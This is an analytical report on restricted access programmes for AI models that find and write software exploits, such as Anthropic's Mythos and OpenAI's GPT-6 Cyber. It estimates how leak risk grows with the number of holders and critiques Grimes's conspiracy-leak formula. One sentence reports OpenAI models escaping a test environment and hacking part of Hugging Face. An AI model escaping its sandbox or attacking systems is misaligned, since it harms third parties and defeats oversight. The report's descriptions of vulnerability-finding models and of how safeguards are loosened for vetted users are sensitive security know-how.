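# Restricted access to AI models that produce exploits: how many parties can hold one before it leaks

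## Models that produce exploits and the programmes that restrict them

Since April 2026, the leading AI developers have withheld their most capable hacking models from the public and given them to selected defenders instead: software makers, security firms, banks, utilities and public agencies. Anthropic started with Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI and Google run similar programmes. The aim is to give defenders time to find and repair weak points in their software before attackers have equally good tools. This head start lasts only while the model stays with the chosen participants, and each new participant is another place it can leak from.

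In a trusted access programme, a developer vets people or organisations before letting them use a restricted model. A holder is any person or organisation that can use the model, whether or not they are on the official list.

### From a flaw to an exploit

A flaw, usually called a "vulnerability" in security, is a mistake in software that someone could use against its users. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner forbids. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed, so users have no update to install against it.

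A case from Google's Chrome browser shows how a flaw becomes an exploit. Web pages contain JavaScript programs, which a Chrome component named V8 runs. To save time, V8 leaves out safety checks that look unnecessary. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a mistake in this process that the company's model GPT-5.6-Cyber found. When a page supplied an undefined value where a whole number belonged, V8 skipped a check and produced a very large number. If the page then uses that number to pick an item from a list of ten, V8 should stop it. But V8 has already dropped the check that the position lies inside the list, so the page reads or overwrites memory that belongs to something else.

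An ordinary page that triggered this flaw would probably just crash. The exploit is a page that triggers it deliberately and places the attacker's own instructions in the memory it has reached. V8 confines such a page to a limited region of memory, and escaping that region generally takes a second flaw, which GPT-5.6-Cyber also found. OpenAI reported the findings to Google, which fixed the flaw.

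An exploit-producing model is an AI model that can do this kind of work with little human help. Like any AI model, it consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer or any safeguards, for as long as they like. Participants in the programmes described here have hosted access rather than the weights. The model stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers, participants send requests and get answers back, and the developer can cut off their access.

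### What the restricted models can do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had used the model over the previous few weeks to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run many firewalls. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

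Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, also reported an exploit that the model wrote for FreeBSD, another operating system. The exploit gave full control of a file server to people who had not logged in. Anthropic also reported that some of its engineers, who had no formal security training, asked the model for a way to run code on a remote machine and had a complete working exploit the next morning.

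The engineers' result matters more for leaks than the number of flaws does. Exploit writing used to be the work of a few specialists, and their scarcity gave some protection. An outsider who gets into a Mythos account can produce exploits without a specialist's skill.

Mythos 5 succeeded the Preview in June 2026, and versions 5.1 and 5.2 followed in the autumn. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores for the two later versions. On CyScenarioBench, a test of attacking skill, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. On a test of rediscovering known flaws, they scored 78.3% and 89.6%. The same page lists a CyScenarioBench score of 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but the two companies' models faced different tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable.

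OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026. It is a version of GPT-6 Astra, the company's general model, with extra training in security work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes its job as finding and validating exploitable flaws within limits that the researcher sets. In tests on the Linux kernel, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model as recently as July, built working exploits for 166 with the same test set-up.

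Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, adds that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, and that the exploits could give an attacker with an ordinary account on a machine root access, the highest level of control. Attackers would therefore mostly use them as a second step, after getting into a machine. OpenAI's researchers also used the model to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, says the software's owners have patched the flaws OpenAI reported.

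OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity on the Preparedness Framework, its scale of dangerous capabilities. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was rated one level lower, "High". Astra is also rated "Critical". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that this means Astra, given suitable tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new exploits without anyone directing the individual steps.

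Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports tests on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no set path to success. Astra succeeded on 63% of the challenges graded Easy, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, compared with between 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top grade, Elite. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber, the restricted model, does better than Astra on most security tasks, so it would probably score at least this well. The results also suggest that this generation of models still could not succeed against some targets, at least without expert help.

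### One model, sold with safeguards and lent without them

Anthropic sells the Mythos models to the public under another name. In June 2026 it announced Claude Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described as a version of the Mythos class, and every Mythos model since has had a Fable counterpart. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public version has safeguards, chiefly classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor traffic and block requests in risky areas. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that these safeguards block most security work on the company's public models, including some that is harmless. Vetted users get the same model with fewer blocks.

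Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 perform almost equally well outside the risky areas. On a test of scientific computing work, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards.

Anthropic is therefore restricting access to a setting. Admitting another organisation to Mythos does not create another copy of the weights, and a thief who stole the weights behind Fable would have Mythos. Mythos is also no longer the only model with the restricted ability. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper general model, scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, higher than Mythos 5.1. With each new generation, more general models need guarding.

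OpenAI's two models, by contrast, have different weights. Astra has been on general release behind safeguards since September 2026, while GPT-6 Cyber has had its own training, part of which removes refusals. OpenAI measured the effect of this training on the previous generation, using a set of requests for advanced attack work such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login. In August, it reported that the public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests and the restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. An earlier restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about the remaining refusals. The test covers requests that OpenAI's staff wrote. It doesn't measure how well the public model resists a patient attacker who disguises the purpose of a request, which is harder to test.

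### Who gets in, and on what terms

Anthropic's first programme, Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026 with twelve named members, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic later rounded the total to about 50. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) put it at around 40 in early May, including the twelve members, so the size of the first group is slightly uncertain.

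On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose them because of how many people a major attack could affect, which it estimated at more than 100 million for most partners (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were reportedly among the newcomers (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). The expansion brought the total to roughly 200 partners (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026).

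That total counts organisations that Anthropic admitted to Mythos Preview. Soon afterwards, a US export order interrupted access to Mythos 5, and access later resumed for a set of US organisations. For part of the year, then, probably well under 200 partners could use the newest model.

The Cyber Verification Program ran alongside Glasswing and at first only relaxed the blocks on Anthropic's general models for security professionals. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged the two into one programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and later models. Higher tiers have fewer blocks and stricter requirements for applicants. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier, according to a Korean summary of the change, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). Six months earlier the model had been open to a few dozen hand-picked institutions.

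OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber (Daybreak for short), has two tiers, Blue and Red. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's tiers as the companies described them in the autumn of 2026.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models for monitoring, incident response and malware analysis |
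| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only | The same models with fewer blocks, for attack tests on systems the user may test |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations only; Glasswing members move here | The same models with the fewest blocks |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Several general models with fewer refusals; no Cyber models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations only, with rare exceptions | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and general models including Astra with fewer refusals |
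| OpenAI: Red plus separate approval | Red organisations that OpenAI selects | GPT-6 Cyber |

Blue and Red access differ far more than their descriptions suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed 2.0% of the attack requests mentioned above, hardly more than the public version. A count of the parties that hold an exploit-producing model therefore needs to include Red members but can largely ignore Blue members. Anthropic's tiers are harder to separate this way because even the lowest includes Mythos.

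Google has a programme too, Fairwind. In it, Shao reports, vetted defenders get the Gemini 4 Argon model without its security guardrails.

Published counts of current holders are incomplete. The latest figure for Glasswing is about 200 organisations, from June 2026. In November, Anthropic described the members of the merged programme that replaced it only as "a set of vetted organizations". CyberMaterial reported in June that about 30 OpenAI partners had GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's own overview of Daybreak explains the rules at length but gives no membership total. Shao described the first customers for GPT-6 Cyber as a "small handful", and OpenAI planned to extend the model to all Red customers within weeks.

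These figures count organisations, but a leak usually requires a person. An administrator at each member company decides which employees can use the model. Programs can also use it if they have an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account to the developer's servers. If 200 organisations had ten users each, 2,000 people would have access. A large software company could have far more than ten users.

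The number of parties with access will also grow, because the developers want it to. Anthropic wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced security tools. That is about a thousand times the number of participants in Glasswing. Anthropic hoped to serve many of them through a general release once its safeguards were strong enough, and planned to enlarge the vetted group in the meantime.

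The admission rules deal mostly with identity and sign-in, and paying does not guarantee entry. An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be an adult with a paid account, prove who they are, and register a physical security key, a small device needed to use the account. Organisations go through a business check by Persona, an identity-verification company, and then OpenAI's own review. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* lists further conditions for Red. A company's staff must use a single sign-on system, and by default GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests from a program only if they come from approved network addresses. Members may not resell the access, pass it on or build it into products for customers.

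Anthropic sets similar conditions. It normally keeps data from the use of a Mythos model for 30 days so that it can look for misuse, though some customers are exempt. Members of the lowest tier have until 15 December 2026 to switch to a phishing-resistant sign-in method and stop using API keys. This suggests that Anthropic sees copied keys as a danger, since anyone who has a copy of a key can use it.

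Hardly anyone is priced out of using these models. Mythos Preview cost participants $25 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) once their free credits ran out, and Mythos 5.2 starts at $8.

Another group of users gets the model's results without access to the model. Since August 2026, customers on Anthropic's enterprise plans have been able to use Claude Security, a product in which Mythos scans their own code. They receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs and cannot ask for an exploit. Other security companies are building Mythos into their products on the same principle. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only specific outputs, because a malicious user needs to converse with the model to steer it. This seems right, but the arrangement shifts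 some of the trust to the companies that build such products, since their systems interact with Mythos directly.

### What can escape

Use of the model, its weights, the flaws it has found, and knowledge of how it works can all leak from a trusted access programme, by different routes. A developer can revoke use of the model but can't take back the other three once they leak.

Access to a model leaks when someone without permission sends it requests, most simply through an authorised user's account. Outsiders gained such access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, within weeks of its announcement. The opportunities grow with the number of holders, since each has staff, devices and suppliers. If the developer hosts the model, it can close the account once it notices the intrusion, but the intruder keeps whatever the model has already produced.

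Theft of the weights is worse, because nobody can switch off a stolen copy. The risk of it depends much less on the number of holders, though, because holders never have the weights. It depends mainly on how many computers run the model and how many people can reach those computers. Cloud providers' security can therefore matter as well as the developer's. Glasswing participants, for example, could reach Mythos Preview through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic.

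The flaws are the least visible of the four and perhaps the easiest to steal. A report on a single zero-day may be only a few pages long, and an attacker can use it with or without an AI model until the maker patches the software and users install the patch. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June 2026, and 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張*, reported over 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds by October.

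Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and patching them, and in October Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough. Until repairs catch up, a successful programme also leaves many organisations holding files of unpublished weaknesses. In April Anthropic protected its own unpatched findings by publishing only a cryptographic hash of each, a fingerprint that can later prove what the company knew without revealing the details.

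Knowledge of how the model works covers the training methods, the instructions that get good results, and the software that runs the model on a large body of code and checks its findings. Developers deliberately share some of this. Anthropic gives trusted security teams, on request, the tools it built to help Glasswing partners find flaws faster. This knowledge does not let an outsider use Mythos, but it helps a rival get more out of a weaker model or build a strong one sooner.

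Strictly, the word "leak" covers only the first three, in which someone without authorisation uses the model or has its weights or unpublished findings. Know-how spreads through job changes, conference talks and published papers as well as through theft, and this reduces the head start gradually rather than at a single moment. A model can also do harm when only authorised people have it. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the company's test environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such harm is a failure of the model's behaviour and would need a remedy even if nothing leaked.

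## How the chance of a leak grows with the number of holders

After outsiders got into Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security firm Contrast Security, said "It was bound to happen" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, 2026). He reckoned that thousands of people at the roughly 40 companies in the programme had access to it. Each company Anthropic added made it more likely that the model would reach someone who shouldn't have it.

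Calculating the chance of a leak requires knowing how many holders there are, how likely each is to leak in a year, and how long they have access. Lindner gave a rough figure only for the number of holders.

### From one holder to many

Suppose that each of N holders has the same probability p of leaking in a given year, and that one holder's leak has no bearing on another's. A single holder then gets through the year without a leak with probability 1 − p. For all N holders to do so, this has to happen N times over, which has probability (1 − p)^N. Over t years it has to happen Nt times. The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

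1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

The chance of at least one leak depends on the number of organisations, N, and the years each has access, t, only through their product Nt, so ten organisations with access for one year carry the same risk as one organisation with access for ten. When p, the chance that one organisation leaks the model in a year, is small, the chance of at least one leak is very close to 1 − e^(−pNt), where e is about 2.718 and pNt is the expected number of leaks.

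If each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the formula gives these results:

| Organisations | Expected leaks in a year | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 39.5% |
| 200 | 2 | 86.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.996% |

The rows for 50 and 200 organisations roughly match the size of Project Glasswing in April and June 2026. The 1% leak rate is an assumption, though past exploit-sharing programmes give some idea of real rates.

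A developer might prefer to start from the risk it can accept. If the chance of a leak must stay below some limit q, rearranging the formula gives the largest number of holders it can admit:

N ≈ −ln(1 − q) / (pt)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a limit of 5% over one year, the top of the fraction is 0.051, so the developer can admit five organisations if each has a 1% chance of leaking per year. To admit 200 within the same limit, the developer would need organisations that each leak only about once in 3,900 years. For 200,000 holders, roughly the number Anthropic expects to need access, each could leak only about once in 3.9 million years, and it is hard to believe that any organisation is that secure.

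For a large programme, the expected number of leaks is a more informative measure than the chance of at least one. If each organisation has a 1% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak is practically 100% for both 1,000 organisations and 200,000, but the smaller group would average ten leaks a year and the larger one 2,000. The expected number is particularly useful if the developer hosts the model and can end a leak once it finds it.

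### An estimate from secrets that came out

All of this depends on p, and hardly anyone has tried to measure how often people who share a secret give it away. The best-known attempt is by the physicist David Robert Grimes, who wanted to test conspiracy theories. He asked, for example, how long NASA's staff could have kept quiet if the agency had faked the moon landings.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumed that the people involved generally want to keep the secret, that any single leak exposes it, and that leaks are rare and independent. Such leaks follow a Poisson process. With an average of φ leaks per year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−tφ). Grimes set φ to 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of people involved and p is the yearly probability that a given person exposes the secret.

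He then looked for real secrets with a known duration and a rough headcount, and found three. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept PRISM, a programme of mass internet surveillance, secret until Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld penicillin from them even after it was known to cure the disease. Peter Buxtun made this public in 1972. Frederic Whitehurst, who worked at the FBI, revealed that its forensic laboratory used unsound methods, which had helped to convict innocent people.

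Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, and he calculated the smallest p consistent with that assumption.

| Case | People involved (upper estimate) | Years until exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

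The lowest value corresponds to one expected leak a year for every 245,000 people who keep a secret, and the highest to one for every 4,100, a rate 60 times as high.

That factor is large enough to change whether a programme looks safe. If 5,000 people can use a restricted model, the basic formula gives a chance of a leak within a year of about 2% with the lowest p and 71% with the highest. To stay under a yearly limit of 5%, a developer could admit about 12,500 people with the lowest p and about 210 with the highest.

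Neither value supports Lindner's "bound to happen", at least within two weeks. Even at the highest p, 5,000 people would have had a less than 5% chance of producing a leak in that time. For a leak to be more likely than not, each person would need a yearly probability of leaking of about 0.36%, 15 times Grimes's highest estimate. Two weeks is also longer than the leak reportedly took, since the outsiders are said to have got in on the day Anthropic announced the model.

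This could have been bad luck, since one early leak is weak evidence of the long-run rate. But the calculation may also be incomplete. Misusing a login is easier than exposing a government secret and takes much less courage. Lindner's headcount also seems to have left out suppliers, which a realistic N has to include. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, one member of the group worked for a contractor of Anthropic, and so was probably not among the employees of the 40 companies.

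### Two errors in Grimes's formula

Grimes's paper contained a mistake that readers found within three days. He wanted to account for groups that shrink as their members die, so he let the group size N vary in a formula that holds only when N is constant. In the resulting graph for 5,000 people with an average age of 40, the chance that the secret had come out rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell. That fall is impossible, because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. nmrqip (2016) compared it to dead patients coming back to life, in a comment on the journal's website titled *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*.

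Grimes called the point useful, and his *Correction* (March 2016) replaces the product tφ with an integral, which adds up the rate as the group's size changes. The corrected curves can only rise over time. His conclusions stayed the same because he had drawn them from groups of constant size.

The correction does matter for access programmes, because they grow. The faulty formula treats the latest number of members as if it had applied from the start, which understates the risk for a shrinking group and overstates it for a growing one. Glasswing had about 50 members for its first eight weeks and about 200 after that. If all of them kept their access, the first year would total about 177 organisation-years, compared with 200 if everyone had joined on the first day. If each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking per year, the chance of a leak in that first year is then 83% rather than 87%.

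The other error remains. Grimes's φ should be the expected number of leaks per year, which is roughly pN and has no upper limit. He used the probability of at least one leak in a year, which cannot exceed 1. In effect, he converted a rate into a probability twice. Kloptdatwel's *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), an article on a Dutch sceptics' site, notes this in a footnote and gives a corrected exponent that grows in proportion to N.

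Because φ cannot exceed one per year, Grimes's formula gives at most a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, however many people know the secret. The chance takes at least three years to reach 95%. Grimes found that it would reach 95% after 3.68 years with 411,000 NASA employees, and after 3.17 years with 714,000 drug company employees. With the same p, the basic formula gives 1.8 years for NASA and about one year for the drug companies.

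The problem is easier to see in Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), which uses the same expression but counts in weeks, with p scaled down to match. The cap then becomes one leak per week, which hardly matters. A group of about 887,000 drug-company employees reaches a 95% chance of a leak in 45 weeks, but the yearly version gives about 160 weeks for the same people and leak rate. A sound formula would give the same answer in either unit, as the basic one does, at 44 weeks.

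The cap has little effect on the three estimates of p. From the same data, the basic formula gives 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ for PRISM, 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ for Tuskegee and 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ for the FBI. The cap matters when someone applies Grimes's version to a large group or to holders who are more likely to leak. For 200 organisations at 1% each, that version gives a 58% chance of a leak in the first year, while the correct figure is 86.6%. Anyone who uses it to plan an access programme will therefore underestimate the risk, and by more as the programme grows.

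### When some holders are much riskier than others

So far every holder has had the same p. But a bank with a large security team and a volunteer who maintains free software are unlikely to be equally secure, and even two banks probably differ. New Glasswing partners must meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get access, which should remove some of the worst risks but won't make all members equally secure.

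Suppose 190 of a programme's 200 organisations are careful, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, and the other ten are careless, each with a 5% chance. The expected number of leaks a year would be 0.19 from the careful organisations and 0.5 from the careless ones, so 5% of the members would account for about 72% of the expected leaks.

The chance of at least one leak in the whole programme is 50.5%. Removing the ten careless members lowers it to 17%, while removing ten careful ones lowers it only to 50%. A developer that limits the number of members without knowing which ones are risky could turn away many defenders and barely reduce the chance of a leak.

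Lindner is still right that each added member makes a leak more likely, but the increase can be tiny. Adding another 100 careful members to this programme would raise the chance of a leak from 50.5% to about 55%. Adding another ten careless ones instead would raise it to about 70%.

The differences in risk between members have little effect on the total chance of a leak. The average risk in this example is 0.345%, and putting that average into the basic formula gives 49.9%, almost the same as the exact answer. However, the developer can't use the average to decide whom to exclude. The average is also hard to estimate, because a sample of twenty members has about a one in three chance of including none of the ten riskiest members.

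### When one failure exposes many holders

The basic formula also assumes that leaks are independent, but organisations buy software from the same suppliers and often use the same login services. An attacker who gets into one of these suppliers or services can reach many holders at once.

Suppose again that 200 organisations each have a 1% chance of a leak in a year, so that on average two of them leak. How those leaks are spread out depends on what the organisations share:

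| Source of the risk | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Average number of organisations exposed when there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Each organisation's own failings | 86.6% | 2.3 |
| 20 suppliers, each serving ten organisations | 18.2% | 11 |
| One supplier serving all 200 | 1% | 200 |

Shared weaknesses make leaks rarer but larger. Real programmes fall between fully separate and fully shared weaknesses, because every organisation has some of each. If half of each member's 1% chance of a leak came from its own failings and half from one supplier that all of them used, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%.

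The table sets each organisation's risk at 1%, but a new supplier usually adds to a company's existing risk, so the table is not an argument for sharing suppliers.

An attack on LiteLLM, a free program that lets companies send requests to more than 100 language models in a single format, shows how large a shared failure can be. A criminal group known as TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's automated build system installed, and used it to get malicious code into two versions of LiteLLM. Those versions were available for only 40 minutes in March 2026, but in that time they exposed cloud passwords and keys for AI services at an estimated 2,500 organisations, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). CloudSEK, the security firm that made the estimate, warned that it had reconstructed the exposure and that others still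 needed to verify it.

The organisations that CloudSEK listed as potentially affected include Nvidia, Samsung and Amazon Web Services, one of the clouds through which Glasswing members can use Mythos Preview. 9to5Mac (2026) reports that Samsung joined Glasswing in June. Neither fact means that anyone obtained a key to Mythos, and the attack took place two weeks before Anthropic announced the model. But when the security researcher Kevin Beaumont tested the stolen credentials in August, some still worked. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that one affected organisation had insisted that it had replaced its keys. A key that nobody has replaced may give access to anything its account has gained access to since the attack.

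In October 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM again (Arghire, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, 2026). Two incidents in seven months suggest that 1% would be far too low an estimate of the yearly risk for widely used AI software.

The harm from a shared failure depends on what leaks. An attacker who wants to use the model needs only one working account, and another 199 serve mainly as spares in case the developer closes the first. But an attacker who gets into 200 organisations may also find 200 separate lists of unpublished flaws. For leaks of these lists, a rare large failure could easily do more harm than several small ones.

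### Whether the three cases are a fair guide

Most critics of Grimes objected more to his data than to his algebra. In the discussion that nmrqip started, the science writer Martin Robbins argued that nobody could derive a general p from three cases, particularly when one result was more than 50 times the others. Chris Bauch, who edited the paper for the journal, replied that three estimates were better than none.

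Both have a point. If leaks happen at random at a constant rate, a single waiting time gives only a rough estimate of that rate. The 95% confidence interval for PRISM runs from about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of nearly 150, even without counting uncertainty about the number of people involved. The estimates can rule out some extreme claims, but a developer can't use them to determine whether 200 members are too many.

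Grimes's sample of cases is also biased, because he could use only secrets that had come out. Nobody has a list of those that haven't. The philosopher David Coady has made this point about conspiracies in general, and *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) applies it to Grimes. If many large groups have kept their secrets, the true p is lower than the estimates from the three cases. The Correspondent, a news site, raises the same objection in its account of the model. Grimes conceded that this bias might inflate his estimates, but thought that his other assumptions more than offset it.

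The most important of these assumptions is the number of people involved. For PRISM, Grimes used the entire staff of the NSA, though he said that far fewer people would have known about the programme. He chose the high figure to be generous to the conspirators, since a larger N gives a lower p. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, suggests that the real number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, p rises a hundredfold, to 4 × 10⁻⁴.

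When these figures are applied to an AI model, p and N have to refer to the same group. Grimes's low estimate is a rate per employee of an institution, including people who never heard of the secret, so multiplying it by the number of people with a login would be wrong. For 2,000 users, ten at each of 200 organisations, the low estimate gives a 0.8% chance of a leak in a year. The rate based on 300 people knowing about PRISM gives 56%. The second calculation is closer to what a developer needs, although the 300 is a guess.

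The Tuskegee figure has problems too. Grimes started the clock in 1947, when he judged that the study had become unethical. Hagen objects that the doctors had deceived the men since 1932, so the secret lasted 40 years rather than 25. This lowers p from 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, a small change next to the other uncertainties. A more serious problem is that the researchers published their results in medical journals throughout, so it is unclear whether the study was a secret in the usual sense.

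The philosopher M. Dentith, whom Hagen discusses, points out that the leakers in Grimes's three cases, Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst, were not conspirators. They came across something they thought was wrong and decided to reveal it. Hagen answers that they still worked inside or for the institutions concerned, which seems enough to keep the calculation valid. But their motive limits how well these cases apply to a restricted model. None of the three secrets came out by accident, whereas an employee might share a Mythos login for money, to impress a friend, or through carelessness with a password.

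Grimes has been criticised for counting too many people. He replies that a small group can't keep a scientific fraud to itself, because other researchers check the results and would have to join the cover-up. This is a reasonable defence for the conspiracies he had in mind, but it doesn't apply to an access programme. A bank's engineers have no reason to see the flaws that a power company has found, and the company can show its own list of flaws to only a few people. Use of the model can't be divided in this way, because every account gives access to the same model.

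### Leaks that nobody sees

Grimes measured how long secrets took to become public, which can be much longer than the time until someone first leaks them. Hagen gives several examples from Grimes's own cases. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward before Snowden. Little changed until Snowden produced documents that proved it. Buxtun tried several times before the press took up the Tuskegee story, and a group of Black professionals wrote to two national newspapers but got no response.

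The rate of public exposure is probably well below the rate of leaks, so the three cases likely understate the danger on this point. Unlike a whistleblower, someone who passes on an exploit doesn't need to be believed, because the buyer can run it and see whether it works. The buyer also has no reason to tell the public. A foreign intelligence service that got into a Mythos account would try to look like an ordinary user for as long as it could.

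A year with no known leak is therefore weaker evidence for a low p than it seems. Suppose a developer with 5,000 users thinks Grimes's lowest and highest values of p are equally likely. If it would notice every leak, a year with no known leak should raise its confidence in the low value from 50% to 77%. If it would notice only half of all leaks, its confidence should rise to 65%, and if it would notice one in ten, only to 53%.

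Lindner drew a stronger conclusion from the April incident, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random group on Discord, a chat service, could get into Mythos, then China had already done so. He had no direct evidence of a Chinese intrusion. The group's success does make a hidden leak more likely, since a state has more skill and patience than hobbyists and would keep quiet about getting in. But it doesn't prove that one happened, partly because the hobbyists had a member who already worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, and a foreign service may have lacked such help.

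### Secret for long enough

Coady also argues that large conspiracies can succeed even if every secret comes out in the end, because many plans need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose. Hagen offers the propaganda for the Iraq war as a possible example, since by the time fairly mainstream sources accepted that there had been a conspiracy, it was too late for this to have much effect.

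Similarly, an access programme has to contain the model only for as long as defenders need their head start. Under the formula, if they needed only a quarter of the time, a developer could admit four times as many of them at the same risk. At 1% per organisation per year, 200 members with access for three months have a 39.5% chance of a leak, the same as 50 members with access for a year.

The trade-off is this favourable only if the risk is spread evenly over the year. The risk may well be highest at the start, when members are setting up accounts, suppliers are connecting their systems and curious outsiders have just heard of the model. A short programme would then still include the most dangerous weeks, and admitting more members would expose more of them to that higher risk at once.

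## What past leaks of exploits and models show about leak rates

The closest precedent for a trusted access programme is the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which began in October 2008. Microsoft uses it to give makers of antivirus and other security products details of flaws in its software shortly before it releases the fixes. Dozens of firms from many countries have taken part. Microsoft has confirmed one leak, and security researchers suspect two more, which is enough to estimate a rough leak rate per organisation.

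Microsoft releases most of its security updates on the second Tuesday of each month. An update also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw it fixes. Before MAPP, security firms had to find the flaw the same way, at the same time as attackers. *Inside the MAPP program* (Van Horenbeeck, 2012) lists what partners now receive from Microsoft: a technical description of each flaw, steps for recognising a file or network message that triggers it, and often a proof of concept, which is a harmless sample that triggers the flaw so that partners can test whether their products detect it. Customers who are slow to install the update then have some protection until they do.

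A proof of concept triggers a flaw without doing anything useful for an attacker, so it is a step short of an exploit. But it saves a skilled attacker much of the work of writing one.

### One proved leak and two suspected ones

In May 2011, the researcher Luigi Auriemma found a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling one computer from another. He gave it to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to software makers. The group told Microsoft in August, and Microsoft released a patch on 13 March 2012. Two days later, a program that crashed unpatched machines was circulating publicly.

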